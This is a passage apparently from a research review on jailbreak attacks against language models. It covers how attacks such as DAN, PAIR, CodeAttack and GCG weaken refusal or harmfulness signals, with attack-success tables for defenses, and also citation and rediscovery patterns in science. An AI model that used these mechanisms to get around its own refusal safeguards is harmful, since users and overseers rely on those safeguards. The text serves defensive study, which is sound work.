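Refusal may take two steps, in which a model represents a request as harmful and this representation then triggers the refusal. An attack could interfere with either step. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found one direction in models' activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Harmfulness was clearest at the last token of the user's request, and refusal at the formatting tokens that follow the request.

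To check that the directions differed, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though the same steering makes models refuse in ordinary use. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also found the distinction in GPT-OSS, a newer open model, where the two directions had a similarity of only 0.16.

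*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how three attacks affect the harmfulness signal and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. DAN, which gives the model a persona, suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR weakened the harmfulness signal but left refusal active. CodeAttack, which presents the request as code, suppressed both. All three attacks led to harmful answers, but through different mechanisms.

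The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with the claim that every attack suppresses refusal, because PAIR was one of the four attacks in Yu's study. The most likely explanation is that Yu's feature mixes harmfulness with refusal, since it comes from contrasting harmful with harmless requests. Chua's group, by contrast, measured harmfulness and refusal at separate tokens.

Chua and colleagues then trained models so that a strong harmfulness signal would also activate refusal, both while the model processed the request and while it generated the answer. They tested this "coupling" against PAIR, CodeAttack and two attacks they had not used in the analysis: PAP, which rewrites requests persuasively, and DeepInception, which uses a fictional setting. The table gives attack success rates, including those after ordinary refusal training on the same data.

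| Attack | Llama, original | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, coupling | Qwen, original | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| PAP | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |

Coupling worked well against three of the attacks but barely helped against CodeAttack. The researchers attribute the weak result to CodeAttack leaving almost no harmfulness signal for the training to strengthen. This is the best evidence here that at least one well-known attack works differently from the others. However, coupling reduced CodeAttack's success from 68.8% to 24.2% on a much larger Llama model, so the difference is not absolute.

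The table also shows why a fix that carries over from one attack to others is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Several attacks can fail together simply because the model has become more cautious. Ordinary refusal training was about as good as coupling against PAIR, and it also made PAP and DeepInception much less successful. Its main drawback was that the models refused many more harmless requests.

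### Newer tests of transfer

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, tested transfer between families more directly. They separated wrapper attacks, which put the original request inside a template, from attacks that rewrite it. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that changed under five wrapper attacks, then steered four models with those features. This defense also worked against another wrapper attack and six rewriting attacks it had not been trained on, and it did better on these than the usual kind of steering.

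This suggests that wrapping and rewriting have something in common. However, five of the six rewriting attacks are versions of PAP that use different kinds of persuasion, so the test covers fewer families of attack than the number of names implies. Assogba and colleagues also found that as steering made models safer, it made them worse at following ordinary instructions. Steering may work partly by making a model less likely to follow any instruction, including those in a jailbreak.

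Another study casts doubt on suppression as the main explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) traced how features influence each other between a prompt and its answer. Attack success was correlated with changes in these pathways (r = 0.461) but not with suppression of safety features (r = −0.127). The reported p-values imply only about 30 pairs of prompts, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of suppression.

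Similarity between attacks may also be a matter of degree. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) trained a detector to recognize prompts from known attack methods and flag prompts from unknown ones, then tested it on 11 methods it had never seen. The closer a method was to a known one, the less often the detector flagged it as unknown (the correlation between distance and detection was 0.98). A detector like this could help find attacks that may repeat earlier ones, but it might respond to similar wording instead of a similar mechanism.

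### Reproducing published attacks in one framework

Comparing attacks is easier when they run in the same software. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents read a jailbreak paper, write a working version of the attack, and check it against the paper. They used it to reproduce 30 attacks, with the original code for 22 and only the papers' text for the other eight.

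The reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with individual results ranging from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. Because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, the reproduced rates were only 0.26 points higher on average. When a result was more than ten points too low, the system made another attempt and kept the better version, but it had no such step for results that were too high. Even so, most of the published attacks seem to work about as well as their papers report.

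Fang and colleagues also report that an average of 82.5% of the code for each attack is shared. It would be easy to mistake this for evidence that the attacks are mostly the same, but the shared code handles tasks such as sending prompts to models and recording the answers. It amounts to 2,014 lines, which the calculation counts in full for every attack. A completely original attack that needed 427 lines of its own would therefore be

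2,014 / (2,014 + 427) = 82.5% shared

The figure is useful to programmers but says nothing about how original the attacks are.

The reproductions do give a reason to distrust small improvements. For five attacks, the researchers compared versions written from each paper alone with versions that also drew on the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and the difference came mainly from details such as default settings. If such details can change the success rate by about 20 points, a new attack that beats an old one by five points may not contain a new idea.

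### What a shared mechanism says about novelty

In every successful jailbreak, the model by definition fails to refuse, so successful attacks probably have something in common inside the model. Finding a weak refusal signal under two attacks is therefore only slight evidence that one repeats the other.

These experiments mostly concern vulnerability, one of the three tests of sameness. Ball's and Yu's results suggest that many jailbreaks exploit a common weakness in how models decide to refuse. Whether the attacks have the same mechanism also depends on what the attacker does to the input. GCG and handwritten jailbreaks seem to disturb some of the same features, but GCG still differs because it uses an automatic search.

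If a paper says that its attack exposes a new weakness, but a defense designed for older attacks stops it without making the model more cautious in general, the claim is probably wrong, because the attack appears to share a mechanism with the older ones. The evidence for a separate weakness is stronger for CodeAttack than for PAP, because coupling had so little effect on CodeAttack in the smaller models.

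An attack that affects features no other jailbreak in an experiment affects may still not be new, because the researchers may have left out an attack already described in a blog post that works the same way.

These methods would be more useful for finding repeats if researchers first tried them on attacks whose relationship is already known, such as the two versions of GCG and the two versions of one template in Ball's collection. If versions of the same attack have much more similar shifts than unrelated attacks do, a high similarity score could flag likely repeats within the catch-all categories of the 932-paper count. If they don't, these measurements are too crude to tell a variant from an attack that merely exploits the same weakness.

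## Citation studies: how much fast-growing fields forget

Experiments can suggest that two attacks exploit the same weakness, but they cannot show whether the researchers behind the later attack knew about the earlier one. The later paper's reference list is better evidence of that. Reading thousands of reference lists closely would take years, so most citation studies measure the age of the cited works instead. If a field's references are getting newer, its researchers may be forgetting older work, or they may just have more new work to cite.

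### How growth lowers citation age

Citation age is the number of years between a paper and a work it cites. If a 2024 paper cites works from 2023, 2020 and 2014, the citation ages are 1, 4 and 10, and the mean is 5.

Suppose two fields are both four years old, and authors in both pick their references at random from everything their field has published. One field publishes the same number of papers every year, and the other doubles its output each year.

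| Age of the earlier papers | Steady field | Doubling field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 papers | 800 papers |
| 2 years | 100 papers | 400 papers |
| 3 years | 100 papers | 200 papers |
| 4 years | 100 papers | 100 papers |
| Mean citation age | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

Authors in the doubling field have no preference for new work, but the papers they cite tend to be newer. The oldest papers receive 25% of the citations in the steady field and only 7% in the doubling field. An old paper is still cited more often on average in the doubling field, because many more people are writing papers. If every new paper cites ten others, an average four-year-old paper receives 2.5 citations this year in the steady field and about 10.7 in the doubling field.

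If a field's output has always grown by a fraction g each year, random choice gives a mean citation age of

(1 + g) / g

The formula gives a mean citation age of 26 years for growth of 4% a year, 6 years for 20%, and 2 years for a field that doubles annually. It also implies that the mean age stays constant under steady growth, so growth alone makes citations younger only if it speeds up.

### Younger references in language-processing research

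Most of the detailed studies concern natural language processing (NLP). *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers* (Bollmann and Elliott, 2020) examined papers from selected NLP venues between 2010 and 2019. The later papers tended to cite newer work, but the rate of citations to papers more than 15 years old stayed fairly stable.

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined a larger collection of 71,568 NLP papers. The mean citation age was about seven years, and authors most often cited papers from the previous year. The share of citations to works at least ten years old reached about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the fall largely to rapid growth in the number of papers and the field's switch to deep learning.

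Reference lists also became about 42% longer between 2014 and 2021, so the share of old references fell more sharply than their number. At those rates, a 2014 paper with 20 references would cite six old papers and 14 newer ones, while a 2021 paper with 28 references would cite five old papers and 23 newer ones.

The different cutoffs could explain why Bollmann and Elliott found a stable rate for the oldest papers. Authors may have kept citing a few classics more than 15 years old while dropping works 10 to 15 years old. The steep decline also continued for two years after their data ended.

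*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Lima Ruas and colleagues, 2025) compared NLP with 20 broad fields. It sampled about 1% of each field's papers from a database of about 240 million and followed citations from 1980 to 2023. NLP had the lowest mean citation age, at 9.4 years, and history had the highest, at 14.9. The share of citations going to works more than ten years old had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning, compared with an average of 2.2% across the 20 fields. The abstract describes the 12.8% and 5.5% figures as falls in citation age, but the analysis behind them concerns the share of old citations.

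Wahle and colleagues also found that NLP researchers' citations to computer science mostly go to papers 4 to 10 years old, while their citations to other subjects more often go back 10 to 20 years. Papers from the companies studied had a mean citation age of 5 to 7 years, compared with up to about 12 for universities. Corporate researchers might therefore be more likely to miss old work, although they may also choose newer topics.

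### Does growth explain the fall?

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, argue that younger references are a natural result of rapid growth. They studied about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. Six of those fields illustrate the pattern:

| Field | Papers, 2013 | Papers, 2022 | Mean citation age, 2013 | Mean citation age, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 219 | 7,133 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
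| Computer vision | 662 | 14,625 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 696 | 13,754 | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Cryptography and security | 460 | 2,843 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 704 | 1,237 | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Partial differential equations | 2,211 | 3,952 | 14.9 | 17.2 |

Citation age fell in the four fields that grew fastest and rose in the other two. It fell 22% in cryptography and security, about half as much as in language processing. These figures cover all of computer security and end in 2022, so they include very little research on jailbreaking chatbots.

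Nguyen and Eger also note that submissions to the main NLP conference rose from 664 to 3,378 over the same period. At that growth rate, about 20% a year, the formula above gives a mean citation age of six years, close to the observed 6.2. The match is partly luck, since the field hasn't always grown at that rate and its authors don't choose references at random, but growth is clearly fast enough to affect citation age.

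Wahle and colleagues disagree, and say that the recent preference for new work persists after they control for growth. Their adjusted measure is

mean citation age / log(V + 1)

where V is the number of papers the field published that year. This adjustment works in the wrong direction. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year and its mean citation age stays at exactly ten years. The adjusted figure falls by 25%, so growth alone produces a decline in a measure that is supposed to remove the effect of growth.

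They report that the adjusted figure for NLP fell by 10.4%, compared with 12.8% before adjustment. The adjustment divides by a growing number, so it should have made the fall larger. The most likely explanation is that the two percentages measure different things, because the 12.8% appears elsewhere in the paper as the fall in the share of old citations.

Their other test correlates the number of papers each year with the mean citation age. In NLP, the correlation was 0.65 in the 2000s and −0.47 in the 2010s, so a larger field did not always have younger references. This is a fair objection to explaining citation age by field size alone. However, citation age should depend on a field's growth rate, and the test uses only its size.

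A better control would compare the citations with the literature available to cite. For each age, a researcher would calculate

share of citations to works of that age / share of existing works of that age

If authors choose what to cite at random, the ratio is 1 at every age. In the doubling field, for example, four-year-old papers make up 7% of the literature and receive 7% of the citations. If the ratio for ten-year-old papers fell over time, authors would be neglecting old work more than growth could explain. Nguyen and Eger similarly call for statistical models that predict how old a paper's references should be.

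The studies agree that references in NLP have become younger but disagree about why. Findings conflict more directly for science as a whole. Wahle and colleagues found that many fields had begun to cite less old work by about 2020. But *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) found that the average age of references in British and American papers in natural science, engineering and medicine was still rising in data up to 2024, as it had for a century. The two groups used different databases for the recent years.

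Even the figures for NLP vary greatly between collections. For 2021, Singh and colleagues report that about 17.5% of citations went to works at least ten years old, while Nguyen and Eger report 3.7%. Changes over time within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

### When attention settles on famous papers

Researchers may also overlook an idea because they keep citing the same well-known papers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) looked for this in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014. They divided the papers into 241 subjects and examined how a subject's citation patterns changed with the number of papers published in it each year.

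They expected large fields to become fixed on established work, for two reasons. Overloaded readers make sense of new papers by relating them to papers they already know, and when new ideas arrive too quickly, they compete so much that none can build up a following gradually. Electrical and electronic engineering shows the predicted pattern:

| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
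|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers every year and correlated each ranking with the next year's. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000.

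In the largest fields, the most-cited papers were cited about as often from one year to the next, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer citations each year. At that rate, such a paper would receive about 16% as many citations per year after ten years. This may help explain how researchers can prefer new papers and still keep citing famous ones. The papers most at risk of being forgotten are a few years old and were only moderately successful, and somebody could easily repeat one without knowing it.

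Larger fields are usually older too, so age could explain some of the pattern. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that their analysis cannot directly rule this out. When they adjusted for the subject and the year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09. Two such increases would add 0.18, much less than the difference between 0.25 and 0.74. They also followed individual engineers and found that the same person became about two percentage points more likely to cite a top paper when the field was ten times larger. This small effect suggests that new people entering the field are not the only cause of the change.

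Other research challenges the claim that attention is becoming more concentrated. *The Memory of Science* (Pan, Petersen and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 837 million references and found that citation inequality between papers had slowly decreased, mainly because fewer papers went uncited. In natural science, the uncited share fell from roughly 30% of papers from 1980 to 10% of those from 2005. The study compared papers from the same year over their first five years, whereas Chu and Evans compared all the papers that a subject cited in a given year. Citations could therefore become more evenly spread among new papers while older, highly cited papers received a growing share of the total.

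The weakest part of the case is the claim that papers in large fields are less "disruptive". Chu and Evans use an index that sorts later papers into three groups:

D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

n₁ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n₂ is the number that cite both, and n₃ is the number that cite only the references. The predicted share of papers scoring above zero is 49% in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% in a field with 100,000.

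Larrègue and Gingras, criticizing a different study, point out that a paper can get a positive score from just three later papers. In that study's data, Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of "disruptive" papers. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) adds that reference lists have grown longer, which pushes the index towards zero. *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) likewise attributes most of a reported decline in the index to growth in papers and citations.

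The index is especially unsuitable for studying rediscovery because forgetting raises the score. GCG extended AutoPrompt's search method, and if later researchers cite GCG but not AutoPrompt, GCG will score as more disruptive. The score is the same whether those researchers consider AutoPrompt obsolete or have never heard of it.

The boundaries of a field are also unclear, as the economist Joshua Graff Zivin observed in Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021). Research on attacking language models is small by the standards of Chu and Evans, but it is part of AI research, which is enormous. Attention within attack research does seem concentrated, since GCG appears in 44% of the papers in which Iyer and colleagues found attacks.

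### How fast research on attacks is growing

The number of papers on language models at 77 leading computer science conferences rose from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024, according to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, surveyed research on the limitations of language models, which include security weaknesses. They used keywords and a language model to filter almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. Research on limitations grew even faster than language model research overall, and made up more than 30% of it by early 2025. One method of grouping papers by topic put 15.9% of 12,261 preprints on limitations, or about 1,950, under security risks. Security also became more prominent among the preprints over the period.

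In Iyer and colleagues' newer collection, the number of papers with attacks rose from 45 in 2023 to 365 in 2025. If an author in 2026 picked references at random from the papers of those three years, 60% would date from 2025, and the mean citation age would be about 1.5 years. A reference list of mostly recent attacks is therefore normal and is weak evidence of carelessness.

### Testing whether attack papers cite older work

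The studies above do not measure how often papers on attacking language models cite adversarial machine learning from before 2022. Someone could measure this using the 863 papers in which Iyer and colleagues found attacks. The reference lists should come from the papers themselves, because Nguyen and Eger found that the citation database Semantic Scholar sometimes omits references or assigns them to the wrong paper.

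The researcher would then need to find out when each cited work first appeared. The 2013 paper on evading PDF malware detectors, for example, became available as a free preprint only in 2017, so a database that records the later date will make the paper look four years newer than it is.

The researcher also needs to sort old references by subject. Many papers cite the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, but citing it doesn't show knowledge of earlier attacks. The references could be grouped into attacks on machine-learning models, ordinary computer security, and everything else. Papers on another fast-growing topic, such as false statements by language models, would provide a comparison. If attack papers cited their own older literature less than those papers cited theirs, even after adjusting for how fast each topic grew, growth alone would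 be unlikely to explain the difference.

A researcher could run a narrower test on one technique by collecting every paper that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, then checking which ones cite HotFlip, universal triggers or AutoPrompt and which cite only GCG. Readers of a paper that cites only GCG can still trace the technique back to AutoPrompt, because GCG cites it. Papers that present the search as new and cite none of the four would be more serious cases.

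### What citations can and cannot prove

Even a perfect count of missing citations would not measure rediscovery, because people stop citing a result's source once everyone in the field knows the result. Almost nobody who trains a neural network cites the nineteenth-century mathematics behind gradient descent. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation".

Something similar could happen to the trick of making a chatbot begin its reply by agreeing to the request. If a 2028 paper uses the trick in passing without a citation, its authors probably assume readers know it. But if they list it among their contributions, they are falsely claiming that it is new.

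Common knowledge in one field may be unknown in another. A security researcher might see no need to cite a source for the idea that programs should keep instructions separate from data, but a reader trained in machine learning might think the idea is the researcher's own. That reader could then credit the wrong paper in later work, even though no one claimed to have invented the idea.

Some famous papers continue to be cited. Chu and Evans mention a 1976 article on measuring protein that has been the most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982. Some methods keep their citations because authors habitually name the source when they describe their procedure. A missing citation is therefore more surprising for a named method than for a general idea.

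A paper can cite earlier work and still relabel it. In the Footnote example, the group that renamed the attack Subtextual Elicitation cited the original paper, and anyone counting citations would record that as proper credit. Authors also cite a paper for many reasons besides acknowledging its influence. Larrègue and Gingras quote Nigel Gilbert's 1977 remark that there was no accepted theory of why scientists cite some papers rather than others, and say later research has confirmed how varied the reasons are.

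An attack paper might cite Footnote in its opening paragraph, as one of ten examples showing that jailbreaks are a problem, and three pages later present the same trick as new. Software that only checks the reference list would miss this, so someone has to read the sentence around the citation and compare the two methods.

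## Priority, competition and simultaneous discovery

A missing citation can also result from simultaneous discovery. Sociologists have collected examples of it for a century, and economists have measured how much the group that comes second loses. Most of their evidence comes from fields quite unlike attack research, so it only suggests what might happen there.

### Merton on credit and multiples

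In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists quarrel so much about who was first. He argued that science rewards originality but lets anyone use a published result, so the discoverer's only remaining property is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the work (quoted at the start of Hill and Stein's 2025 paper *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*). On this account, even modest people fight over priority, because their profession rewards them with credit.

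In 1961 Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He thought discoveries made only once were the ones that needed a special explanation. Some only look unique because another discoverer never published, as often happened with the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish. Others would have been multiples, but a second group read the first group's paper and gave up. The claim is hard to refute, since one can always suppose that somebody else would have made the same discovery. Merton also thought multiples were useful because they make other scientists more likely to take up a discovery promptly.

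The best-known list of examples dates from 1922, when William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any one inventor. The list includes the steamboat, with five rival inventors, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*.

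Critics object that many of these multiples were not the same discovery. James Rumsey's steamboat pumped a jet of water out of the stern, while the Marquis de Jouffroy's had paddle wheels, so they are the same invention only if inventions are classified by purpose rather than mechanism. Jouffroy's boat also came more than twenty years before Robert Fulton's. The historian Thomas Kuhn similarly observed in 1959 that a dozen people credited with discovering the conservation of energy had often said rather different things.

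The objection is weaker when the matching result is very specific. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions, and their results are hard to describe as two vaguely similar ideas. Likewise, two papers with the same unusual formula for choosing tokens probably contain the same method, whereas two that both use role-play to jailbreak a chatbot may have little else in common.

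### A model of chance discovery

The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1963 that chance alone could produce many cases of multiple discovery. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. Some of them would reach for the same apple, and some apples would go untouched. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed the idea into a general account of multiple discovery.

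Suppose that people find each idea an average of λ times, and that every idea is equally easy to find. The number of times that people find a given idea then follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k finds is

λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

The chance that nobody finds the idea is e^(−λ), and the chance that exactly one group does is λe^(−λ). Among ideas that somebody has found, the share found more than once is therefore

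1 − λe^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−λ)) = 1 − λ / (e^λ − 1)

This is 23% when λ is 0.5, 42% when λ is 1, and 69% when λ is 2.

Price compared the model with 264 multiples that Merton had collected. With 1,000 ideas and λ = 1, it predicts 184 ideas with two discoverers, 61 with three and 15 with four. Merton's collection had 179, 51 and 17. Price could choose both λ and the number of ideas, which makes the match less impressive. The model also predicts fewer than one idea with six or more discoverers, but Merton had 11.

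The model is one reason to expect more repetition in a fast-growing field. Iyer and colleagues analyzed a collection of attack papers that contains 74 from the first half of 2024 and 259, or 3.5 times as many, from the first four months of 2026. As an illustration, two fields could differ in size by this factor but draw on the same 1,000 ideas, with λ = 0.5 in the smaller one.

| | Smaller field | Larger field |
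|---|---|---|
| Average finds per idea (λ) | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Total finds | 500 | 1,750 |
| Ideas found at least once | 393 | 826 |
| Ideas found more than once | 90 | 522 |
| Share of found ideas that are multiples | 23% | 63% |
| Share of finds that repeat an earlier one | 21% | 53% |

Researchers in the larger field do 3.5 times as much work but find only 2.1 times as many distinct ideas. More than half of their findings are repeats, even though nobody has been careless.

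These percentages depend heavily on the starting value of λ, which nobody has measured for attacks. If λ began at 0.1, the share of multiples would rise only from 5% to 16%. The example also assumes that the stock of ideas stays fixed, but each new kind of model or product creates new things to attack. If the stock also grew 3.5-fold, λ and the rate of repetition would not change.

The model also assumes that researchers don't read each other's work. This makes it overestimate repetition, because people who see that an attack has already appeared will usually work on something else. Treating all ideas as equally easy to find has the opposite effect. If half of them had λ = 0.9 and the other half λ = 0.1, the average would still be 0.5, but 34% of found ideas would be multiples instead of 23%.

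### What scientists lose by coming second

To measure how much losing a race harms researchers, one needs to know that two groups were doing the same work and that the loser would have published anyway. Hill and Stein found suitable data in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, they must have been racing, usually without knowing it.

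They identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The team whose structure became public second was only 2.6% less likely to publish its paper, but it was nearly 20% less likely to get into a top-ten journal, and its paper received 21% fewer citations. The second paper therefore still got about 44% of the pair's citations.

Most of the second paper's citation penalty came from the journal it appeared in. Among papers in the same journal, the difference in citations was only 4%. This suggests that editors and reviewers care much more about being first than readers do, or at least that readers mostly follow the journals' judgment.

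Losing a race affected newcomers' careers more. Novice scientists who lost received 34% fewer citations than winners for their later work, compared with 16% fewer for veterans. Reputation also affected how citations were split. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure lab that beat a well-known one got only 46%.

Scientists seem to overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the penalty for it. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%. The observed rate was about 3%. They also expected the scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations, nearly three times the measured penalty. If people who study attacks are similarly pessimistic, they may hurry more than the real risk justifies, but nobody has surveyed them about this.

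Teams that lost the race earlier, after collecting their data but before depositing a structure, took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that had already deposited. They tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does, and some used the winner's result to help solve their own structure. A group that finds its jailbreak in somebody else's preprint could respond just as productively, by testing more models or explaining why the attack works. It could also make a small change and give the attack a new name, which would be harder to do with a protein structure.

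The size of the penalty may be different in attack research. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper mostly confirms the first, whereas two papers on the same kind of jailbreak may use different models and experiments. Structural biologists are also unusually secretive, and 80% of those surveyed said they rarely or never share preprints.

### Racing and the quality of the work

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same database to ask whether competition makes research worse. The database scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so quality can be judged without regard to the paper's importance or writing. They estimated each project's potential from what was known about the protein before the project began, such as how many papers already discussed it.

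They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of this scale with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects, which studied the proteins other scientists most wanted to understand, were about 60% more likely to involve a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but with quality scores about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

To check whether important proteins are simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover many kinds of protein and who had less interest in publishing first. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker in those groups, as expected if competition is part of the cause. In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, they randomly varied how much competition researchers imagined. Those who imagined more expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

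Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. A typical structure costs about $120,000 to solve, and the total cost of this repeated work since 1971 is between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, depending on the assumptions. Some of the repeated work was useful, but it would have been unnecessary if the first teams had worked carefully.

Haste probably also makes people search the literature less carefully, since a search takes time and can only weaken a paper's claim to novelty. This link between competition and uncited rediscovery is plausible but has not been measured, since the survey asked about quality checks on experiments and the database does not cover missing citations.

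### How often people find the same software flaw

Computer security researchers have measured rediscovery more directly. A flaw in a program has a location in the code, so an engineer can usually tell whether two reports describe the same one. Governments want to know the rate of rediscovery because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves the program's users exposed if somebody else finds it.

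*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, mostly of high or critical severity, in four widely used pieces of software. It counted a rediscovery when different parties reported the same flaw, and found an overall rate of 12.7%. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from a private group that kept its finds secret, and measured how often outsiders found and disclosed the same flaws.

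| Study | Flaws | Share found by others |
|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox browser | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2015–2016 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL encryption library | 2 of 57 flaws |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private stockpile, 90-day intervals | 0.87% (median) |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private stockpile, one-year intervals | 5.76% (median) |
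| Ablon and Bogart | Private stockpile, all 14 years together | 40% |

The studies' results differ partly because they count different things. Herr and colleagues count any two parties who report the same flaw to the developer, while Ablon and Bogart count only overlaps between one private group and the public. That group was looking for flaws it could use in attacks, and may have used different techniques from people who report flaws to developers. The time allowed for rediscovery also makes a large difference, as the jump from 0.87% to 40% shows.

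Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries, because criminals and spies don't announce the flaws they find, and few people report a flaw the developer has already fixed. Herr and colleagues point out that two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

Duplicate reports can also inflate the rediscovery rate. An earlier version of *Taking Stock* relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's database, but some of those duplicates came from the same automatic testing system or the same person. Removing these and revising the sample reduced the rate by about three percentage points. Even when two different people report a flaw, one may have started looking in that part of the code because they knew the other was working on it.

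These data also test the Poisson model. If every flaw were equally easy to find, Chrome's rate of 10.8% would imply that only about 7% of its rediscovered flaws had three or more finders, but about 20% did. For Android, the model implies about 15%, but the actual figure was about 30%. The most likely explanation is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. If the same is true of attacks on language models, a few obvious ideas will account for a large share of the repeats.

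Rediscovery rates for software flaws should not be applied directly to jailbreaks. People can report a flaw only until the developer fixes it, but they can keep reinventing a published jailbreak for years. It is also harder to judge whether two jailbreaks are the same than whether two flaws are.

### Finding flaws with AI

AI systems have since begun to find many software flaws, which could make rediscovery more or less common. The security company Echo had three AI models search the same software, and they found 121 potential flaws, not counting duplicates and false alarms. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that only one was found by all three models. But each of another 20 was found by two models, so 17% had more than one finder. That is within the range for Chrome, Firefox and Android, although the methods are too different for the comparison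 to mean much.

Google compared BigSleep and Fuzzilli, two systems that search for flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. BigSleep uses a language model, while Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, which generates large numbers of test programs and looks for crashes. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37 between April and September 2026. The overlap was 25%, but comparing finds this way tends to underestimate overlap, probably in part because engineers may fix a flaw before the other system reaches it. In dedicated experiments on flaws reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%.

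The V8 comparison also shows how much a count can depend on recognizing duplicates. Fuzzilli initially had 178 reports labeled as vulnerabilities, nearly five times the final number. The reporting software sometimes counted one flaw as two because the flaw caused slightly different crashes.

Overlap is likely to be higher when people use the same tool. A Serbian news report, *AI lovci na bagove zatrpali Linux bezbednosnu listu* (2026), describes researchers using the same AI systems to look for bugs in Linux, getting the same or very similar results, and reporting them separately to the security team. If many researchers ask the same few models for new attack ideas, they may also arrive at the same attacks. That would violate the Poisson model's assumption that people search independently, and would increase repetition even in a field that wasn't growing.

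### Novelty and concurrent work at conferences

Researchers publish much of their work on language models at conferences, where reviewers judge whether a paper is original. In 2025 the reviewer guidelines for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, listed originality among the main criteria but said that a paper doesn't need an entirely new method. New insight into existing methods could also count, so a careful variant or an honest replication was formally eligible.

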